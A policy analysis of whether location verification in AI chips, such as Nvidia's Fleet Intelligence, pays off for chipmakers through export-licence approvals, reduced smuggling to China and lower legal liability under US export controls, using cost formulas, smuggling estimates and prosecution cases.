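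In 2024 the research institute RAND published a working paper on the same idea by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues. Its subtitle, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, begins "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items". The items are the advanced chips, and the computers containing them, on the US control list. An exemption would be worth more to a chipmaker than a better chance of approval, because it would remove the application and the wait.

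rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests a threat instead. BIS would tighten the controls on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse, and spare those with security features. One method would be to lower the number of chips that exporters may send to a single firm each year under a licence exception. A verified chip would again be easier to export than an unverified one, so the chipmaker would have a similar reason to adopt the feature. But it would be adopting it to avoid a loss that the government had created, which is barely voluntary.

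The US government has tried versions of this trade. Under the validated end user programme, BIS vets a company in advance so that exporters don't need a licence for each shipment. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have given companies and countries access to large clusters of advanced chips if they accepted certain security measures. The baseline security obligations for validated end users were not due to take effect until January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody learned whether buyers would have accepted those obligations in return for easier shipments.

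A trade that did take effect concerns China. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips below a performance ceiling, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what an applicant must provide in return:

- evidence that the exports will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would serve them;
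- evidence that the computing power shipped to China in that product is at most half of what American customers have received;
- confirmation that the chips are not for military use, with a list of remote users from China and seven other countries;
- a description of the buyer's physical security and of how it screens its customers;
- tests by an independent American laboratory, on samples from every shipment, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the applicant claims.

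The rule's conditions do not include location verification. This makes sense for chips that BIS has allowed into China, because the remaining danger is that the wrong user will get them, and location checks are too coarse to distinguish a permitted data centre from a military one nearby. The rule does show that BIS will improve an applicant's chances in exchange for evidence. BIS also expects companies to respond, and forecast 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when they no longer face a presumption of denial.

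Better chances of getting a licence did not lead directly to sales. In March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that security requirements had held up shipments to China and might persuade China not to buy at all. US officials were also considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with AMD's comparable chips counting towards it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Such a limit would cap orders however good a chipmaker's verification was.

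The closest the US government has come to rewarding chipmakers for monitoring was a draft rule in March 2026 that would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. Alper and Nellis reported that under the draft, even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. Sellers could qualify for an exemption if an exporter such as Nvidia or AMD monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to use software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster. Monitoring its own products would have made a chipmaker's sales easier, much as the optimists propose.

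In a Chinese analysis of the draft, Fudan University gave two reasons buyers might dislike such a bargain. If location verification became a condition of the exemption, US regulators could trace the servers of research institutions in Europe and Asia, and a company could lose its exemption if its equipment left its approved site. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason, and an official called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

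The government has drawn up two offers that would have rewarded buyers or sellers for accepting security measures or monitoring, and abandoned both before anyone could use them. A chipmaker deciding whether to spend money on building verification into its chips has to consider that the next offer may be abandoned too.

### The "incentives" amendment

Congress has considered making the reward more definite. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version of the Chip Security Act to a larger bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have directed the Commerce Secretary to "develop incentives" for the whole industry to adopt chip security mechanisms. The Secretary would also have had to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, including any recommendations for loosening export controls on particular countries when the chips sent there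 carried such mechanisms. This is the licence credit that GeoComply and its allies have in mind, although the Secretary would only have had to consider recommending it.

The amendment would have weakened the incentive it created, because it would have made the mechanisms compulsory for exported data-centre chips within a year of enactment, about five months after the report. Once every exporter has a mechanism, none can use it to stand out from competitors. Officials might become more willing to approve sales to Malaysia in general, but that would help all sellers.

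The definition of a chip security mechanism is also broad enough to include periodic audits at the customer's site and statements from a trusted American company that all the chips under its control are accounted for. Exporters would choose the cheapest method that qualified, so even a generous incentive might lead to more audits and no change to the chip or its software. The annual reviews, which would begin two years after enactment, are more likely to encourage voluntary adoption. If the Secretary identified improvements beyond the basic requirement, the amendment called for incentives to adopt them, although the Secretary could later make them compulsory. No such law was in force in early December 2026.

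### How much approval has to improve

Without a published reward, a chipmaker has to estimate whether a check would win enough approvals to repay its cost. The calculation needs six quantities:

- N, the number of chips that buyers want and that need a licence;
- m, the margin on each chip, meaning its price minus the cost of making and selling it;
- c, the cost of checking each chip that the chipmaker sells;
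- F, the fixed cost of developing the check and running its servers;
- p0, the chance of approval without the check;
- p1, the chance of approval with it.

The expected profit without the check is p0 × N × m. With the check it is p1 × N × (m − c) − F, because the chipmaker pays c only on chips it sells but pays F whatever happens. Adoption pays if the profit with the check is higher, which rearranges to:

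(p1 − p0) × N × m > p1 × N × c + F

The left side is the margin on the additional approvals, and the right side is the whole cost of checking.

In an example with invented figures, a chipmaker wants to export 100,000 chips at a margin of $20,000 each and has a 50% chance of approval without the check. Adding the check costs $100 per chip plus a fixed $50 million. The chipmaker expects to earn $1 billion without the check and $1.99 billion × p1 minus $50 million with it, where p1 is the chance of approval with the check. The check breaks even if it raises the chance of approval by about 3 percentage points, to about 52.8%. If it raised the chance by 10 points, the chipmaker would gain about $144 million.

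The fixed cost accounts for 2.5 points of that 3-point hurdle, so the hurdle is much higher for a company that sells fewer chips. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the chance of approval would have to rise by about 25 points. Below about 5,050 chips, the check would lose money even if it made approval certain. If a company has already built the software for other reasons, F is zero and a rise of a quarter of a point is enough. Nvidia may be close to this position with Fleet Intelligence.

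The check might also speed up approvals without making them more likely. Suppose BIS would eventually approve all 100,000 chips, and each month of delay costs the chipmaker 2% of its margin (also an invented figure) because buyers turn to rivals or wait for a newer model. That is $40 million a month, so the $60 million check has to bring approval forward by a month and a half to break even.

Washington often drops its offers, so a chipmaker needs a larger promised improvement to justify building verification. If the company sees only a one-in-four chance that BIS will still reward verification when the check is ready, the improvement has to be four times as large, or about 11 points. A software check that takes months to build is less risky than a hardware feature that takes years, because the policy has less time to change.

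The formula also treats N as fixed, but N would fall if some buyers refused to purchase a chip that reports on itself. Fear of penalties for diversion, on the other hand, would increase the benefit. Even so, at these margins the check costs little compared with the sales at stake, so GeoComply's prediction is plausible as long as a refused licence means a lost sale.

### When refused chips can go elsewhere

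When chips are scarce, a refused licence need not mean a lost sale. The chipmaker can sell the same chips to the next customer in the queue, so a refusal costs it only the difference between the two margins. If the chips earn m′ elsewhere, the condition becomes:

(p1 − p0) × N × (m − m′) > p1 × N × c + F

The other invented figures in the next table are the same as before.

| Margin on a refused chip sold elsewhere | What approval must gain for the check to pay |
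|---|---|
| $0 (the sale is lost) | 3 points |
| $10,000 | 6 points |
| $15,000 | 11 points |
| $18,000 | 29 points |
| $19,000 | The check loses money even if approval becomes certain |

If the chipmaker can earn the full $20,000 by selling the chips elsewhere, it gains nothing from approval, so no check can pay for itself.

The November rule makes it easier to find another buyer. An American cloud company can put GPUs in Malaysia without a licence, so chips that BIS refuses to a Malaysian neocloud might go to Microsoft or Amazon in the same country. But Nvidia could still prefer the neocloud, because the largest American cloud companies also design their own chips, and a seller with only a few big customers has less bargaining power. Foreign buyers who can't get American chips may also switch to Chinese ones and not come back. These are reasons to value a licence beyond the margin on one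 sale, but they are harder to quantify than sales to buyers who are already waiting.

A reseller is far less able to replace customers it loses to a licence refusal. International Computer Concepts set up its Asian hub after building a customer base in the region, and it can't easily replace a refused Malaysian customer with a large American cloud company that deals with Nvidia directly. It loses most of its margin on a refusal and pays nothing towards developing the check. Rudometkin can therefore be sincerely keen on Fleet Intelligence even though Nvidia, which makes it, has much less to gain from the same licence.

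The evidence on supply in late 2026 is thin, but it points towards a shortage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held an event on the "Memory Chip Crunch" on November 20 (advertised on the page of Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). AI accelerators need large amounts of fast memory, so a memory shortage would limit how many Nvidia and AMD can make. In its conditions on sales to China, BIS also assumes that exports could leave American buyers waiting. In a November 30 statement quoted by Martin, Nvidia supported "first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries, which matters only if chips are scarce.

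None of this evidence measures how many accelerators were available or what another buyer would have paid for a chip that was refused a licence. If supply was as tight as these signs suggest, the licence motive was weaker in late 2026 than the 3-point figure implies, at least for the chipmaker. The motive would strengthen again if production caught up with demand, and chipmakers that expect this may want a record of verified shipments before then.

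### Evidence that would settle the question

The most important missing fact in the formula is p1 − p0, the difference verification makes to the chance of approval. A published comparison of approval rates would help only if that difference is large. Detecting a 3-point difference around a 50% approval rate by the usual statistical standards would take about 4,400 applications with verification and 4,400 without. With 100 of each, a researcher could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more. The comparison could also mislead, because careful companies are more likely to adopt checks and would probably win more licences even without them.

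Written policy would be better evidence. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, and chipmakers that expect verification to help them get licences can ask BIS to credit it explicitly. If BIS makes location reports a condition of the first licences for the five countries, that will also show that it values them. Any terms that result from Singapore's request for trusted access may or may not mention verification.

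Individual decisions could also be informative if BIS or the applicants disclosed them. Suppose two similar Malaysian neoclouds applied for the same chips and only one had enrolled all its GPUs in Fleet Intelligence. If BIS approved the enrolled company within weeks and kept the other waiting for months, resellers across the region would quickly notice. If BIS refused both because of their Chinese customers, resellers would learn that it cared more about who was renting the chips than about where the chips were.

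## What smuggling costs and earns a chipmaker

A chipmaker has normally already been paid for a smuggled chip, because somebody bought it first. That weakens the argument that smuggling hurts its business, which is one reason besides winning licences that it might want location checks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling into China by a research group that tracks AI computing, lists a broker known as Mike who moved 4,800 chips. The hardware cost about $180 million at the manufacturer's price and sold for $230 million. Middlemen took the $50 million markup, and the rest went to the companies that made the servers and the chips inside them.

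Smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so Nvidia would earn more by selling to Chinese buyers directly. But US law bars Nvidia from selling them its best chips, and selling to a smuggler earns more than not selling. Nvidia gains less from selling to smugglers when chips are scarce, because another customer would have bought the same chips at about the same price.

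### Who bears the costs

Smuggled chips compete with the weaker ones that Nvidia is allowed to sell in China. When the United States lifted its ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, grey-market demand seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI. But a Chinese company that buys a smuggled Blackwell instead of a licensed chip is still buying from Nvidia indirectly. Nvidia loses only the difference between its profits on the two chips, and it could even earn more on the smuggled one.

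Smuggled servers also lack proper support. They need spare parts and repairs like any others, but the owner can't easily ask the manufacturer for them without revealing where the servers are. This mostly hurts the buyer, and it hurts Nvidia only if customers blame its products for the breakdowns.

Damage to the company's reputation is more serious. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia has responded by creating several senior posts for compliance and security. The server makers and resellers in its supply chain face suspicion too.

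The largest commercial risk is that Washington restricts sales to honest customers as well. BIS justified its November licence requirement for five countries by citing the risk of diversion there. In March, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, and Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency. Restrictions also affect companies that had nothing to do with the smuggling. All the chip models in Epoch AI's tables of cases are Nvidia's, but AMD's exports to Malaysia now need licences too. The military consequences of smuggling fall on the United States and its allies, not directly on chipmakers.

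### How many chips

Estimates of smuggling have grown quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. For 2024, CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That median is an extrapolation from known cases, not a count of chips. CNAS multiplied an estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

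Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026, covering smuggling through the end of 2025. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Its median is 660,000, with a 90% confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and it combines two calculations:

- The first starts from indictments and news reports alleging the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts them for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scales up for smuggling that nobody has detected. This gives a median of about 530,000.
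- The second starts from the market inside China. Like the CNAS model, it multiplies sellers by sales, and then adds chips that buyers import without going through a dealer. This gives about 700,000.

The first calculation depends heavily on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two results agree, but both draw on some of the same journalism, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

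Customs records offer a partly independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though customs offices can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when they record different countries of origin.

Smuggling can matter a great deal to China while contributing only a few percent of a chipmaker's revenue. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for all the leading designers' chips together. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of that total, with a range of 1.5% to 8%, but about a third of China's computing power. Smuggling's share of Nvidia's own sales would be somewhat higher than 3%, since the total includes other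 companies' chips.

### What is proved, charged and reported

The best-established cases are small. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that reached China in the Hao Global case, based on a plea deal. Other prosecutions rest on allegations. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips worth millions of dollars to China through Thailand (MCAC, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, 2026).

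The largest prosecution concerns servers that Super Micro made. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The indictment gives a firm figure for only part of this trade, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

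One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro and its head of business development. The US attorney said the defendants lied "to drive sales and generate revenues", a plain example of the incentive problem, but the indictment also alleges that they deceived the manufacturer's own compliance staff. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

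Until December 2026, suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, rested on press reports and an unfinished investigation. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) summarises the reports. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000. Nvidia says it later identified "substantially" all the chips by visiting more warehouses, but hasn't said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and much of its known business was renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which was generally legal.

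On December 8, prosecutors added a Chinese national, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, among others. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, and that the charges do not accuse Nvidia. The link also complicates estimates of the scale of smuggling, because Epoch AI treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips as separate. If they overlap, its tally of allegations counts some chips twice.

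### What Jensen Huang has said

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, calling smuggling "just a fact". In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a large customer it had come to doubt. Huang later told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's inspectors see inside some boxes at its data centres.

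Jensen Huang changed his public position in December 2026. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that he had admitted to House lawmakers that some Nvidia chips ended up in China. Two days later he told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." When Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier denials, he said they were not lies, because he had believed Megaspeed wasn't diverting chips. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), says only that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them or would do so.

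Nvidia also changed how it described Fleet Intelligence. In 2025 it presented the software as an opt-in tool for managing data centres, and a May 2026 blog post recommended it for viewing a fleet, monitoring its health and checking the integrity of GPUs, according to Martin. In his testimony, Huang described the same product as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A company that says it sees no smuggling has little reason to advertise a remedy. Once Huang had acknowledged the problem, Nvidia could point to the software as evidence that it was doing something, whether or not the software had caught anyone.

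### Inspections, customer checks and trackers

Location checks have to be compared with other ways of catching smugglers, some of which need no new technology. The most obvious is in-person inspection. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly prepared thousands of dummy servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Nvidia also inspects and says it will continue to, but Epoch AI's list of smuggled chips includes an order of 2,400 that was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

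Checking the customer before the sale costs less and can be effective. Grunewald writes that the buyer in the Super Micro case was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm, and that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A seller that asked where the servers would be installed could have become suspicious without any checks built into the chips. In most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had an obvious use for. According to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's customer checks.

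Other proposals focus on the shipment. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends that the government certify distributors, require exporters to use approved logistics firms, and replace paper shipping documents with digital ones that are harder to forge. Investigators can also hide a tracker in a suspicious shipment. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went to the declared buyer first and then left in different boxes, so a tracker in the packaging would have been little use. A tracker inside a server could have survived the repacking, but smugglers who know about trackers can open the case and look for one.

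A check built into the chip keeps working after delivery and covers every machine, not just the sample an inspector sees. Repacking doesn't affect it, and a dummy server can't pass it. It could also reach further down the supply chain than Nvidia's sales staff can. Huang told senators that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", and a built-in check can work there as easily as at the first buyer's premises.

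Unlike an inspection, a location check can't find a chip in a warehouse, because a stored chip can't report its location. If Nvidia is right that most of Megaspeed's missing GPUs were in storage, location software would have shown 50,000 chips not reporting, and someone would still have had to open the boxes. But Nvidia would have known sooner which serial numbers to look for.

### What silence means

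Smugglers won't enrol, so an opt-in tool can catch them only through silent chips. A short formula shows how suspicious that silence should look. Let s be the share of chips that are smuggled, and e the share of honest owners' chips that report. If no smuggled chip reports, then:

chance that a silent chip is smuggled = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × (1 − e))

Taking s as 3%, in line with Epoch AI's median, gives these results:

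| Honest chips that report | Chance that a silent chip is smuggled |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 99% | 76% |

Enrolling half of the honest owners barely helps. Even with 90% enrolled, about three out of four chips that don't report belong to honest owners.

Fleet Intelligence was far below that level in late 2026. Nvidia said on November 30 that it covered more than 100,000 GPUs, compared with the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. If each covered GPU is worth about two and a half H100s, roughly what Epoch AI's figures imply for a Blackwell chip, they make up a little over 1% of the world's stock.

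Making enrolment a condition of sale raises e. It also lets a seller ask any buyer whose chips haven't appeared in the system to explain why, and hold back the next order until it gets an answer. In early November, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence to be official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Later that month it announced the wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States.

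If that rule had applied to the Super Micro servers, with 30 days allowed for installation, those sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-June at the latest, two months before the manufacturer's audit. The buyer had been ordering since 2024, so noticing the first missing batch might have stopped later ones. Early warning would have been especially valuable if, as prosecutors allege, the scheme grew over time.

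This only works if the seller knows who has each chip. Unless server makers and distributors pass on records of who bought which one, Nvidia may see that a GPU isn't reporting but not know whom to contact. A smuggler could also buy through a company that Nvidia doesn't class as a neocloud, or run the chips in Malaysia for a month and then ship them elsewhere. Nvidia could notice that those chips had all stopped reporting at once, but too late to recover them.

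Fleet Intelligence also can't attest older Hopper GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips made up about half of the alleged diversion in the Super Micro case and about 80% in the Megaspeed case, so the tool would have missed a large part of the first even with full enrolment. This gap will narrow as newer chips replace Hopper, provided smugglers don't switch to the older ones.

Chips that haven't been smuggled also stop responding, because machines break, networks fail and some data centres are deliberately offline. If 1% of these chips are unresponsive at any time, a company with 10,000 GPUs will normally have about 100 that don't respond. A smuggler could hide a few dozen missing chips among them, but not 5,000. Catching only large schemes may be enough, since the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations together account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's tally of diversion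 cases. Large schemes are easier to discover, though, so the tally may understate small ones. Reporters in China have found scores of dealers, many of them selling only dozens of chips a month, and nobody knows how much of their stock came from a few big diversions.

### Whether stopping smuggling pays

As a rough calculation, suppose a check would stop half of all smuggling, which would cost the chipmaker about 1.5% of its sales at Epoch AI's median estimate. Suppose new export restrictions would cost it 15% of sales (an invented figure). Leaving aside the cost of the check itself, stopping the smuggling would pay if it reduced the chance of those restrictions by more than 10 percentage points. That threshold is 5 points at the low end of Epoch AI's range and about 27 at the high end.

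A shortage of chips doesn't change the threshold much. Because another buyer is waiting, the chipmaker loses less when it turns away a smuggler, and also when Washington closes a market. Both losses may then be small beside the cost of investigations and bad publicity, which a shortage doesn't reduce. That cost probably made stopping smuggling worthwhile for Nvidia in late 2026. In 2025, when Huang was still denying that smuggling happened and prosecutors had yet to bring the Super Micro case, stopping it could easily not have been worthwhile.

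Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds could provide a first measure of how much smugglers have contributed to sales, if orders from little-known companies fall sharply once it takes effect while established companies buy as before. Prices in China would help to interpret the drop. A higher markup on smuggled chips would suggest that supply had tightened, whereas an unchanged one would suggest that smugglers had found other sellers. The Commerce Department's response matters just as much, because if diversion through Malaysia falls and BIS removes the country from its list, chipmakers will have seen that reducing smuggling reopens a market. If Malaysia stays on the list, they will have given up the smugglers' orders without gaining easier access to honest customers there.

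## Legal liability with and without verification

A chipmaker loses some revenue by refusing a smuggler's order, but filling it can bring a penalty of twice the sale's value. A location check could lower the risk of a penalty by letting the chipmaker show that it took care. It could also raise the risk, because some dealings become illegal once the chipmaker knows where its chips have gone. The net effect depends mainly on whether the company acts on the results.

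### Penalties and the meaning of "knowledge"

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil penalty for violating the Export Administration Regulations without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. A federal appeals court accepted this approach under an earlier export law in a 1993 case involving Iran Air. The maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce adjusts levels of civil monetary penalties for 2025* (2025) gives the fixed sum as $374,474. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left agencies without the inflation data they needed, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*. Twice the value is the higher figure for any sale above about $187,000, which a few data-centre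 GPUs can exceed.

Criminal penalties require proof that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing the conduct was unlawful. A company can then face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and individuals can also face up to 20 years in prison.

In February 2026, Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, paid a civil penalty of about $252 million, the maximum allowed. According to BIS (2026), it sent about $126 million worth of ion implanters, which embed atoms in silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a licence. The buyer was SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without permission. Applied Materials also had to commission audits of its export compliance. The company blamed a misunderstanding of the regulations (Applied Materials,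 2026). If that account is right, it paid as much for an honest mistake as it could have paid in a civil case for a deliberate violation.

Selling through intermediaries doesn't remove the risk either. In April 2026, BIS settled with a Californian manufacturer that had sold cleaning brushes worth $400,088 to two listed Chinese companies through distributors, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). BIS imposed a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, but suspended it. The maximum for the 18 violations would have been about $6.7 million.

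Cadence, which sells chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to criminal charges and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Staff at its Chinese subsidiary knew the customer's name was an alias for the university.

Several prohibitions apply only to a company with "knowledge", which the regulations define to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The US law against bribing foreign officials has used the same test since 1988, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog. Under that law, the test covers companies that pay an agent and deliberately avoid asking where the money goes. A chipmaker that sells through distributors can be in much the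 same position if it avoids asking where its chips go.

### How verification can protect the seller

A chipmaker accused of supplying China has to show what it did to prevent diversion. Signed location reports are stronger evidence than a customer's written promise, because they come from the machines and carry dates. They can also show when the chips moved. If a cluster sent reports from Malaysia for eight months and then stopped, the chipmaker can argue that it made a lawful sale and that someone else broke the rules later.

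An early warning also limits the number of violations, since BIS can charge each shipment separately and a warned seller can refuse later orders.

The seller can also use the warning to report a violation before the government finds it. BIS calls this voluntary self-disclosure, and the penalty guidelines that the trade-rules site CustomsMobile reproduces give substantial credit for it. They set a starting point that depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether BIS considers the case egregious, meaning especially serious. On an $80 million sale, the starting points are:

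| | The company disclosed it first | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $40 million | Up to $80 million |
| Egregious | Up to $80 million | Up to $160 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for other factors, including the quality of the company's compliance programme. Location checks could count as part of such a programme, but BIS has not promised credit for them. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends visits to data centres, independent auditors and written statements from customers, but does not mention location checks.

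A voluntary disclosure has to reach BIS before the government learns of the violation from another source, so speed matters. A company that finds a significant violation and deliberately does not report it also risks a higher penalty. Under these guidelines, a location check is most valuable to a chipmaker that would report the violations it found.

### What knowledge makes illegal

BIS's *Part 764* prohibits anyone from selling, moving, financing or "otherwise servicing" an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A chipmaker that learns a cluster has reached China without a licence can therefore break the law by providing routine support, such as replacing a failed GPU or helping the operator fix a fault. Firmware updates are probably covered too.

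This creates a problem for location software. The daily integrity check in Fleet Intelligence also benefits the GPU's owner, so if Nvidia knew that a GPU was unlawfully in China, continuing to run the check might count as a service. But stopping it would end the reports. BIS could resolve this by permitting sellers to keep tracking diverted chips. The regulations already let a company that discloses a violation ask for permission to keep dealing with the goods.

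Location reports may also change which company learns of a diversion first. When Nvidia sells through a server maker, the server maker exports the finished machine and has to vet the buyer. If the GPUs report to Nvidia, Nvidia may learn of a diversion before the server maker does. A chipmaker worried about liability could have the reports go to the server maker or an independent verifier, but it would then lose the early warning that lets it refuse the next order.

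### A cluster that moves

In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker sells 2,000 GPUs for $80 million to a cloud company in Malaysia, under a licence that names a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Six months later, the buyer secretly ships them to Shenzhen.

Without a location check, the chipmaker may not notice that the buyer has sent its GPUs to China. It may go on answering the buyer's technical questions, sending spare parts and selling the buyer another $80 million worth of GPUs. It has not acted with knowledge unless something else should have alerted it, such as repair requests from the wrong time zone. It may still be liable for the first sale if the buyer already planned to send the GPUs to China, because that sale could then count as an unlicensed export to China. BIS could seek a penalty of up to $160 million without proving fault. But it can also close a case with a warning letter or no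 action, and a seller that had vetted the buyer carefully would have a good argument for leniency.

With a location check, a landmark in Hong Kong receives correctly signed replies from the GPUs in 3 milliseconds. They must be within 450 km of Hong Kong even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, and Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km away. Once the chipmaker has ruled out a fault in its own system, it can hardly deny a high probability that the GPUs are in China. Its position changes in four ways:

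1. It has to stop servicing those GPUs, including with spare parts and probably with updates.
2. It can't ship the second order unless it finds an innocent explanation, because the customer has apparently broken the terms of the first.
3. It has to decide whether to go to BIS. The regulations impose no general duty to report a customer's violation, although a licence may, but if its own sale might have been unlawful, disclosure could halve the starting point for a penalty. After a first notice, it has 180 days to submit a full account.
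4. If it wants to help recover the GPUs or repair them, it should ask BIS for permission first.

If the chipmaker ships the second order anyway, it faces up to another $160 million in penalties, and BIS would have good grounds for calling the case egregious. Prosecutors could also charge the people who saw the alert and approved the shipment. The check makes a careless seller much easier to convict, and it lowers a careful seller's legal risk but costs that seller an $80 million order.

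Most signals will be less clear than this one. GPUs that stop reporting could be in Shenzhen, in a warehouse or behind a broken network connection. If only half of honest owners have enrolled, a chip that isn't reporting probably belongs to an honest owner, but if almost all have enrolled, it has probably been smuggled. The regulations give no figure for a "high probability", but a seller could defend ignoring a missing report much more easily in the first case. Missing reports will therefore count more against chipmakers as they deploy location checks more widely.

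A large company may also receive an alert that nobody acts on. Export Law Blog points out that the regulations do not explain when a company as a whole knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. GW Thompson Law raises a similar question about BIS's charges against a company called Unisol, asking whether an outside tip-off that the recipient may never have read is enough to establish knowledge. An unread warning on an engineer's dashboard raises the same question. Hundreds of Nvidia's enrolled GPUs could be not reporting for innocent reasons, and after a scandal investigators could ask why nobody had followed up on a particular one.

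### Whether ignorance protects a company

The law gives limited protection to a chipmaker that avoids verification so as not to learn where its chips are. BIS's 2025 guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" and lists 11 red flags that a seller can check for without any technology in the chip. They include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, an unknown installation address and a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling. BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres above 10 megawatts. A seller that ignored several of these signs could have knowledge in the legal sense even if it received no location reports.

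BIS can also make it harder for companies to claim ignorance by publishing what it knows. In 2025 it announced that some Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, had probably been made in breach of US rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as giving industry the agency's own knowledge. BIS could do the same for a smuggling route or a group of resellers.

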